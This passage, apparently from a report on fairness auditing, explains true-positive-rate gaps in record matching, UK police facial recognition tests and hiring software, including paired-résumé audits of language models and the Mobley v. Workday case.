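bias = ∫₀¹ |TPRₐ(θ) − TPR_b(θ)| dθ

This is the average gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For one matcher, the gap was 14 points at 0.1, about 1 point at 0.5 and 3 points at 0.95, and the average was 4.4 points. The average suits an organisation that lets different departments choose their own thresholds, or that uses scores to rank possible matches for a human reviewer. An organisation with one fixed threshold should look at the gap at that threshold, since the average also includes thresholds that nobody would use.

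### Calibrating a matcher's scores

Moslemi and Milani reduce the bias by changing the scores after the matcher has produced them. In this work, calibration means making scores comparable between groups, which differs from calibration within groups as defined earlier. Their simpler method, Calib, takes four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many pairs from each group. No one needs to know which pairs are true matches.
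2. Find where a new pair's score ranks within its own group.
3. Look up the score at the same rank in the other group.
4. Replace the pair's score with the average of the two, weighted by the groups' shares of all pairs.

Suppose a pair of women's records scores 0.60, higher than 90% of women's pairs, and the men's pair at the same percentile scores 0.80. If women's pairs make up 40% of the total, both pairs get a new score of 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.72.

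The two groups now have the same distribution of scores, so their selection rates are equal at every threshold. This is demographic parity, which can make true match rates less equal when one group has a larger share of true matches among its pairs. For the neural matcher HierGAT on the Amazon and Google products, Calib increased the average gap in true match rates from 15.0 to 26.2 points.

The second method, C-Calib, first predicts which pairs are matches. Matching scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so it places a cut-off midway between the two clusters. It then applies the same four steps separately to the pairs above the cut-off and the pairs below it. This lowered HierGAT's average gap from 15.0 points to 6.2. On this data set and one other, C-Calib reduced by less than 0.3 percentage points the chance that a true match outscores a non-match.

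C-Calib's main weakness is that it relies on guesses about which pairs match. If a matcher gives many of the women's true matches a score of 0.3, C-Calib treats them as non-matches and compares them with other non-matches, so their scores will probably stay low, even though these are the women a fairer system most needs to find. In theory, the remaining bias has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that depends on the share of wrong guesses. C-Calib should therefore work best for matchers that already separate matches from non-matches well.

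Neither method makes a matcher better at telling apart two people, such as Qingming Huang and Qing-Hu Huang. Calib never changes the order of scores within a group, so it has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. It also requires the system to know which group each pair belongs to.

The results also depend on where the collected scores come from. On song records, Calib cut Ditto's average gap in selection rates from 10.8 points to 0.7 when it used scores from the test records. When it used scores from the training records, the gap instead grew to 13.9 points. Moslemi's earlier version moves scores only part of the way and chooses the distance that shrinks the gap most. On product records from Walmart and Amazon, it halved DeepMatcher's average gap from 32 points to 16, but for two other matchers, leaving the scores unchanged gave the smallest gap.

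Nearly all the groups in these experiments were kinds of product, song or publication. The exception was a set of publications grouped by whether any author had a female first name, where the average gaps in true match rates started at about 2 points or less. The method still needs to be tested on records about people where the gap is large.

Another remedy is to use a different matcher for each group. Shahbazi and colleagues built this into FairEM360, their audit tool. Ten matchers and two groups give 100 combinations, and the tool shows the user those that no other combination beats on both fairness and the performance of the worst-served group. Picking the best matcher for each group may not close the gap. In the test on academics, the best true match rates excluding naive Bayes were 96% for China and 90% for Germany, a gap of 6 points. The random forest alone had a gap of 7 points.

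### Asking a large language model

Ditto compares records using a small pretrained language model. Newer systems ask a large language model whether a new record belongs with those already on file for a person. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that the model's answer depends on how many records are on file.

Researchers tested how the number of known records affects matching on 266 French companies, using official registration numbers to determine whether two records belonged together. Each model saw between one and sixteen genuine records of a company, then a new record from either the same company or a different company with a similar name. Going from one record to sixteen raised the false match rate by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open-weight models, and by 24 and 22 points in two Claude models.

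One of the open models, Qwen2.5-32B, found 18% of the true matches with one record on file and 88% with sixteen, while its false match rate rose from 4.5% to 37%. It became slightly better at telling the companies apart, but most of the change came from accepting records more readily. Every open model was also more likely to accept another company's records when one of the four records on file already belonged to that company. For Qwen3-32B, the acceptance rate rose from 33% to 65%.

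These were companies, not protected groups, but the effect could easily create a gap between groups of people. If a hospital or police force holds longer files on one group, a model like this would tend to find more of that group's true matches and add more strangers' records to their files. An auditor who compared only true match rates would conclude that the system favoured the group with the longer files.

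Auditors should therefore also compare people with files of similar length. The effect disappeared for Czech and Bulgarian companies, where one record with a full address was enough to identify the company. For French companies, Han and colleagues found a simple remedy for five of the models. Setting one threshold on labelled data let these models find 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches, with no detectable loss of precision.

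### How engineers score face matching

Face matching uses the same rates under different names. In one-to-one matching, engineers usually report the false non-match rate, which is 1 minus the true match rate, alongside the false match rate. For one-to-many searches they use two other terms:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person, among searches for people who are in the database.
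- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anyone above the threshold, among searches for people who are not in the database.

The second rate is measured per search rather than per comparison, so it depends heavily on the size of the database. If comparisons were independent, a rate of 4% in a database of 180,000 images would mean about one false match in every 4.4 million comparisons. An algorithm with a very low false match rate in one-to-one use can therefore produce many false candidates when searching a large database.

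The true positive identification rate also depends on how many candidates the system may return. A system that always returns its 200 closest faces will nearly always include the right person if that person is in the database, but it will return 200 wrong candidates if the person is not.

In NIST's 2019 study, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to 100, whereas false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The best-performing algorithms have changed since then, but Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persist in NIST's latest one-to-one results.

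### The British police test

Police in the United Kingdom compare stills from sources such as security cameras and doorbells with a national database of about 19 million custody photographs. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The government published the test results in December 2025.

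The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examines the Cognitec algorithm that police were using. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and gender. It made 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

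Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | True positive rate: Asian | Black | White | False positive rate: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
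| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm made no false matches, but it found a smaller share of the Black volunteers than of the others. At 0.80, the true positive rates were within one percentage point of each other, and an auditor who checked only those rates would have passed the system. But searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false candidate about 55 times per 1,000 for Black people, 40 times for Asian people, and less than once for white people.

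The figure for white volunteers probably reflects a single false match, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The difference is still far larger than chance would produce.

The average for Black volunteers also combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, where the errors were missed matches, Black men had the lowest true positive rate of the six groups, at 83%.

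The Home Office's summary reports a true positive rate of over 99% at the setting police used. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that level only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differed most between groups. The summary says the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

### Who appears on the list of candidates

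In this kind of search, a false match directly harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photograph. Since most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, the mix of people police search for also affects who gets wrongly listed.

The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match police arrest numbers. The first column below is calculated from those numbers. The other columns give each group's share of top-ranked candidates when the right person wasn't in the database.

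| Group | Share of searches | Share of false candidates, no threshold | Share of false candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

Black women account for 1% of the searches but 9% of the false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Applying the threshold reduces the number of false candidates in every group, because only 13% of these searches then return anyone, but the remaining false candidates are less evenly spread across groups. White men are still the largest group among them, and the laboratory notes that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

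These shares are not forecasts for the national database, because the test database contained equal numbers from the six groups and the national one almost certainly does not. The national database is also about a hundred times as large, so with the same threshold and composition, it would return roughly a hundred times as many false candidates per search.

Police rely on people to catch these errors. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and both must look for other evidence. The laboratory didn't test how well these checks work. Comparing the faces is hard because the algorithm has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person in the photograph.

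The police responded by reissuing their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. By November 2026, inspectors had reported on 291,341 searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The article recommends that a second trained person agree with any match and that police keep a written record of their checks. An audit comparing groups would need such records, since they would show whose false matches the reviewers failed to catch.

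### The replacement algorithm

The government has also bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers. On Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, the lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, and the highest score for photographs of two different people was 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the true positive rate was 100% and the false positive rate was 0% in every group.

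Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 90.2%, compared with 95.3% for Black men. Cognitec's algorithm, by contrast, had missed more of the men. An audit of one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how its successor will perform, even when both undergo the same kind of test.

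A perfect result in a test of this size doesn't rule out a real error rate above zero. Black women made up 60 of the 401 volunteers, so they probably accounted for about 590 of the searches for people who weren't in the database. No errors in 590 independent searches is consistent with a real false positive rate of up to 0.5%. If all the searches for one person tend to succeed or fail together, the real rate could be as high as about 5%.

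Real searches are also harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, but a blurred still from a security camera will lower the scores of true matches. A larger database will raise the highest score among strangers. Both changes narrow the range of thresholds that gave perfect results and might eliminate it.

Under the laboratory's definition, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass. At a threshold of 2,010, the new algorithm's false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences among the six groups fell just short of significance, so the algorithm would count as equitable at that threshold.

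In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the settings on this and other evidence and to monitor accuracy and fairness in use. Tests in live police work were due in early 2026. That November, the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Monitoring in use now matters more than another laboratory test because it can cover the poor images and the full database.

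Police also use live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The laboratory tested an algorithm called Apollo 4 for this purpose with lists of 1,800 and 18,000 images. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups in either rate at thresholds of 55 and 63. It gives no result for the third and lowest threshold considered, 50, where false matches should be most common.

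### Which rate to check first

Equal true match rates are enough when a false match does almost no harm or is easy to undo. A retailer looking for its best customers on another company's list can focus on finding the same share of them in every group, because a false match only means that the wrong person gets an offer. An office searching its files for duplicates can do the same if a clerk checks every suggested match against reliable documents before merging any records.

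False match rates must take priority when the system acts on a match automatically or exposes someone to suspicion. If a hospital merges two patients' records by mistake, a doctor may give one patient the other's treatment. If a bank merges two customers' accounts, each may see the other's money. Moslemi recommends high thresholds in both settings, accepting that the system will miss some matches. A phone or passport gate needs the same caution, because a higher false match rate for one group makes its members easier to impersonate.

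The auditor must also measure how often false matches occur among the people they harm. In a search of old security footage, those are the people in the database. With live cameras, they are passers-by. When an officer photographs people in the street to check their identity, they are the people photographed. The same algorithm can have different gaps between groups in these three uses.

In such cases an organisation can set the highest false match rate it would accept for any group, find the thresholds that keep every group within that limit, and compare true match rates only at those thresholds. A limit on the overall rate isn't enough. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the Cognitec algorithm had a false positive rate of 0.2% overall but 1.2% for Black women.

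If the police had set a limit of 1% for each of the six groups, only one of the five thresholds in the table, 0.90, would have met it. At that threshold, the algorithm found 99% of Asian men and 83% of Black men. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 might have been a better compromise, but with the new algorithm no compromise was needed, at least on good photographs.

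## Checking systems that match people to jobs

Auditors of hiring software seldom know which applicants would do the job well, so most audits measure something other than a true positive rate. Software can do well on one of these audits and still have a large gap in true positive rates between groups.

| Audit | What it compares | Does it measure a TPR gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation prediction | How often software recognises women's and men's occupations | Yes, for people already in the occupation |
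| Paired résumés | Decisions on the same résumé under different names | Only if every résumé is a true match |
| Labelled shortlist | The share of each group's true matches who reach the shortlist | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Selection-rate audit | The share of each group's applicants whom the software selects | No |

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The best-known study of TPR gaps in this field is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It used almost 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers took the occupation stated at the start of each biography as the true label and removed it from the text. They inferred gender from the pronouns, then trained several kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the remaining text.

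For each occupation, they subtracted the true positive rate for men from the rate for women. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the more this gap tended to favour women. In male-dominated occupations such as surgery, the classifiers missed a larger share of women than of men.

A recruiter who used such a classifier to search for candidates would make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 150 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the classifier correctly identifies 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 90 women and 680 men, so women make up 15% of the surgeons but less than 12% of those the recruiter sees.

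Base rates help explain the pattern. Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a nurse equally well. If most men with such biographies in the data are surgeons and most women with them are nurses, the most accurate guess is "surgeon" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that learns to guess this way makes fewer errors overall, but it misses women who are surgeons and men who are nurses.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then removed first names and gendered pronouns from the biographies. The gaps shrank but still followed the occupations' gender balance, because other words, such as "husband" or the name of a women's college, also carry information about gender.

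Later researchers tried to remove that information in other ways. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) penalized the classifier during training for predictions that correlated with people's names. This reduced gender and race gaps with almost no loss in the overall true positive rate, and the trained classifier did not need names to make decisions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) took the list of numbers representing each biography, removed the direction in those numbers that best predicted gender, and repeated the process until a simple classifier could no longer predict gender from them. This also reduced the gaps, though it sometimes lowered accuracy.

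In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the stereotypes in a language model before training it to predict occupations. This did little to reduce the gaps in its predictions. Bias in the data used for that training explained the gaps better. An employer that buys a carefully designed general model and trains it on its own hiring records should still test the resulting model.

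These studies measure true positive rates directly, and their labels are fairly reliable because people usually know their own occupation. But each label is a job the person already has, so the studies can show whether a search for surgeons will overlook women who are surgeons, but not whether software identifies people who could do a job they have never held.

### What a paired-résumé audit measures

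In a paired-résumé audit, researchers give the same résumé two names, such as one more common among Black Americans and one more common among white Americans. They submit both versions and compare how often each gets a callback (an invitation to the next stage). Since the qualifications are identical, a consistent gap is evidence that the name affects the decision.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the main experiments. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap within employers of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names, based on about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

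A callback gap is usually a mixture of two other gaps. If q is the share of the résumés that are true matches for the job, then

callback gap = q × TPR gap + (1 − q) × FPR gap

Suppose 40% of the résumés are true matches and the callback rate is 2 percentage points higher for white names. That gap could come entirely from a 5-point advantage for white names among true matches, or entirely from a 3.3-point advantage among the other résumés. Even if the overall callback rates were equal, the software could favour white names by 5 points among true matches and Black names by 3.3 points among the rest, because the two effects would cancel out. The callback gap is certain to equal the TPR gap only when every résumé is a true match.

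Even then, the audit measures only the effect of the name. Suppose the classifier in the running example never sees names, but misses a larger share of suitable women than of suitable men because it gives low scores to people with career breaks. An auditor who changes only the name on each résumé will find no gap, because both versions contain the same career break.

Paired audits have one important advantage over comparisons of real applicants. The two sets of résumés have exactly the same spread of qualifications, which rules out infra-marginality. If the software calls back one name more often than another, a difference in qualifications can't explain the gap.

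### Language models now often favour Black and female names

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of audit on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They drew about 6,000 entry-level American job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs to test for race and 48,048 to test for gender. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

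The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white and male names. No later model significantly favoured white or male names, and many favoured Black names, female names or both. The table gives the callback gap in percentage points for some of the models.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
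| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 in favour of Black names | 0.2 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The race gap for Gemini and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest race gap in the study, 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B had no clear race gap, but it favoured women.

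Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train their models' behavior after the initial training on text. This is plausible because the reversal appears across eight companies' models and the race and gender gaps tend to move together. But the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can't show how typical that model was of its time.

The average gap can also be small when many individual decisions change. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two versions in 3,643 pairs, about 15%. The reported gap implies that the answers favored the Black name in roughly 2,180 of these and the white name in roughly 1,460. The name therefore seems to have changed the outcome for many candidates in both directions. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since two white names might also have produced different answers.

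The test was also much simpler than real hiring. The models received the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work. Nobody labelled which candidates suited which jobs, so the gaps can't be converted into TPR gaps. Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap, for example, doesn't mean that it finds 5.8 points more of the suitable women than of the suitable men.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Other studies the paper reviews found different patterns. In one, language models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and in another, a GPT model gave women higher scores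 but Black men lower ones.

Keita and colleagues found a gap in favour of men in the salaries that models estimated from résumés. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. Each model was used to estimate a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

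The versions differed in wording as well as names. Men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. Using 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues measured the effect of this wording separately from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four of the eight, where they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

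A model could therefore select women for interviews more often and still recommend lower salaries for them. An employer that uses a model for both tasks needs to audit both. True positive rates can't measure the salary gap, because a salary estimate isn't a yes-or-no decision and the study has no correct salary to compare it with.

### Counting true matches in a shortlist

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add true labels to a paired audit, which makes it possible to measure a TPR gap. A language model first writes some résumés that match a job and some that don't, all without personal details. It then adds details such as a name, age, home location, languages or a disability, while keeping the qualifications the same. Six of the seven researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

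Recruiting software usually ranks applicants, so the positive decision is a place in the top K of the list. The true positive rate is then

TPR at K = true matches in the top K / all true matches

Yashwant and colleagues tried the method on five jobs with 100 basic candidates each. They compared a neutral version of each résumé with nine versions that combined other characteristics. The neutral version described a young man with a French name who lives nearby. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, ranked the candidates by how similar their résumés were to the job description.

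With the neutral details, 84% of the true matches reached the top 15. Across the nine other versions, the rate ranged from 82% to 88%, so no gap exceeded 4 percentage points, well within the 10 points the method allows. Five of the nine versions did better than the neutral one and three did equally well. The only version that did worse described a young woman with a North African name, a disability and a long commute. Since all of these details changed together, the test can't show which of them mattered.

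The reported rates are consistent with only 50 true matches, ten per job, so the 4-point gap amounts to two candidates and the one unfavourable result to a single candidate. The labels followed a fixed alternating rule rather than a recruiter's judgement. Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method, not as evidence about any system in use.

The TPR test can't detect some kinds of bias here because the study ranked each version of the résumés separately, so the women with North African names were compared only with each other. If the software had taken the same number of points off each of their scores, their order would have stayed the same and the TPR gap would have been zero. In a real applicant pool, the same penalty could push them all off the shortlist.

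In this case the researchers also compared the scores directly, and the average changes were tiny and slightly in the candidates' favour. This may be partly because another language model first reduced each résumé to fields such as role, skills and education, which would remove most personal details before the ranking. But small changes in score moved candidates by four to five places on average, so an auditor should also put the versions into one pool and see who reaches the shortlist.

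Auditors must also be careful when combining results from several jobs. Suppose one job has 30 true matches, 20 of them women, and another has 10, 2 of them women. Each job's shortlist has 15 places.

| | Women who match | Women listed | Men who match | Men listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Second job | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Both jobs | 22 | 12 (55%) | 18 | 13 (72%) |

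The software lists half of the suitable women and half of the suitable men for the first job, and all of both groups for the second. The combined figures show an 18-point gap only because a larger share of the women than of the men applied for the first job, which has too few places. An auditor should compare true positive rates within each job before averaging them. The combined gap may still reveal a problem, such as an employer that sets shorter lists for the jobs women want, but changing the ranking wouldn't solve it.

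### Companies that test their own products

Companies have the applicant records that an outside auditor needs, but they also have an interest in the audit's result. Four employees of Eightfold, which makes hiring software, wrote *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Eightfold's product, Match Score, with nine general language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs.

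Match Score was more accurate than the language models and fairer across racial groups. It scored a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. With Match Score, the lowest selection rate for any racial group was 96% of the highest, compared with at most 81% with the language models.

In the data, a candidate is labeled successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Anzenberg and colleagues could therefore have reported the share of successful candidates in each group that the software selected. Instead, they reported selection rates among all candidates. They liken differences in these rates to differences in equal opportunity, but the rates measure demographic parity, which can differ widely from equal opportunity.

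The choice of threshold also makes the selection rates less informative. The study counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the median, and by that rule Match Score selected more than 60% of most groups. Few employers interview that large a share of their applicants. At such a lenient threshold, a system might select 64% of one group and 60% of another, a ratio of 0.94. At a realistic threshold, the same system might select 6% and 4%, a ratio of 0.67.

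The success label may also favour Match Score. If recruiters saw its ratings when they decided whom to interview, a high rating could have helped cause the success it predicted. Eightfold also trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the language models had no such training. An independent auditor with access to the data could settle much of this by reporting true positive rates by group, at realistic thresholds, for jobs where recruiters hadn't seen the scores.

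Unlike paired audits, which compare identical résumés under different names, the study removed names before any model read the résumés, so its racial gaps must come from other information. GPT-4o selected 66% of Black, 69% of white and 77% of Asian candidates. A language model can favour Black names on identical résumés and still select Black applicants at a lower rate from a real pool, because the rest of their résumés differ. Neither result shows whether the model selects an equal share of the suitable people in each group.

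### What anti-discrimination law compares

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule excludes one group much more than another. As Giannopoulos and colleagues explain, a court considering disparate treatment may ask whether the decision would have changed if only the person's protected characteristic had been different. A paired-résumé audit tests nearly the same thing, although it doesn't prove intent. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and it allows a rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

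Evidence of disparate impact in the United States usually begins with selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection ratio below 0.8 counts against the employer. A classifier can pass or fail this rule whether or not its true positive rates are equal, as these versions of the running example show.

| Classifier | True positive rate: men, women | Selection rate: men, women | Selection ratio | Four-fifths rule |
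|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80%, 60% | 38%, 20% | 0.53 | Fails |
| Equalized odds | 80%, 80% | 38%, 24% | 0.63 | Fails |
| Lower threshold for women | 80%, 80% | 38%, 30.4% | 0.80 | Just passes |
| Women chosen at random | 80%, 38% | 38%, 38% | 1.00 | Passes |
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 40%, 20% | 0.50 | Fails |

As under demographic parity, a system that chooses women at random satisfies the rule, but a perfect classifier does not. Lowering the threshold for women lets in just enough additional unsuitable women to satisfy the rule, but using a separate threshold for each gender may itself be illegal.

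An employer whose hiring practice fails the four-fifths rule can still defend it by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. True positive rates could matter at this stage. An employer whose test finds 80% of suitable candidates among both men and women has a better argument that the test measures ability than one whose test finds 80% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women.

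Courts can also narrow the comparison to qualified people. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the US Supreme Court compared the people in a job with the qualified people in the labour market. The selection rate among qualified applicants is the true positive rate if "qualified" means the same as the true label. In practice, "qualified" often means only that someone meets the minimum requirements, which is a much weaker condition than being likely to do the job well.

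New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, or the share of the group that scores above the median, and divides it by the highest group's. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to find out which applicants were qualified, so an employer can comply without measuring a true positive rate.

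Each violation can cost up to $1,500, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A state comptroller's audit criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Employers that want to know whether a tool overlooks suitable people should start with the required audit, then ask the vendor for the tool's results on candidates whose suitability someone has checked.

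### The law in December 2026

The US government has moved away from disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing them. The order is unrelated to equal true positive rates, despite its title. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines. These probably include the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

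An order can't repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so job seekers can still bring their own lawsuits against employers. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove an official rule of thumb, but courts could still consider unequal selection rates as evidence.

States have moved in the other direction. Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending against a discrimination claim by arguing that an AI system made the decision. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state. Yashwant and colleagues also list a 2026 Colorado statute and California privacy regulations on automated decisions, each with its own rules on protected characteristics and what companies must disclose.

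The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, which creates duties including formal assessment before use and monitoring afterwards. The Act requires developers to examine their data for bias but doesn't prescribe equal true positive rates or any other statistical criterion. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so employers need to check which date applies.

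### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about hiring software is against Workday, whose products thousands of employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He says he sent more than 100 applications to companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff and so reproduces old biases. Workday denies this and argues that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

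Workday wasn't the employer, so the court first had to decide whether anyone could sue it for these decisions. In July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claim. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's claims, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

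In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar. The court looks more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Employers typically ask it to break up the group at that stage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

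Workday did so on November 10, 2026. It also opposed a September request to let the plaintiffs represent much larger classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says applicants described the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as at nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge has not ruled on these arguments and will hear them on March 9, 2027.

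The case shows how hard it is to get the data for even a simple comparison. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the records contained no ages. To measure a gap in true positive rates, someone would also have to judge reliably which applicants were suitable for each of thousands of jobs.

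## Choosing a definition for recommendations and ranked lists

Job sites, shops and dating services mostly rank people and products instead of accepting or rejecting them. Equal true positive rates can still guide these systems, but someone must first decide what counts as a positive decision when every person or product is on the list and few users scroll to the end.

### Why the criterion needs adapting

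A classifier can accept every suitable person, but a results page has a fixed number of places. If 40 suitable men and 20 suitable women compete for ten places, the highest true positive rate the groups can share is 10/60, or 17%. Men would then get 6.7 places and women 3.3, which is impossible on a single page, so a site can equalise the rates only on average over many pages.

Positions in a ranked list also differ in value. Recruiters look at the first profile more often than the tenth, but both count as found in the true positive rate.

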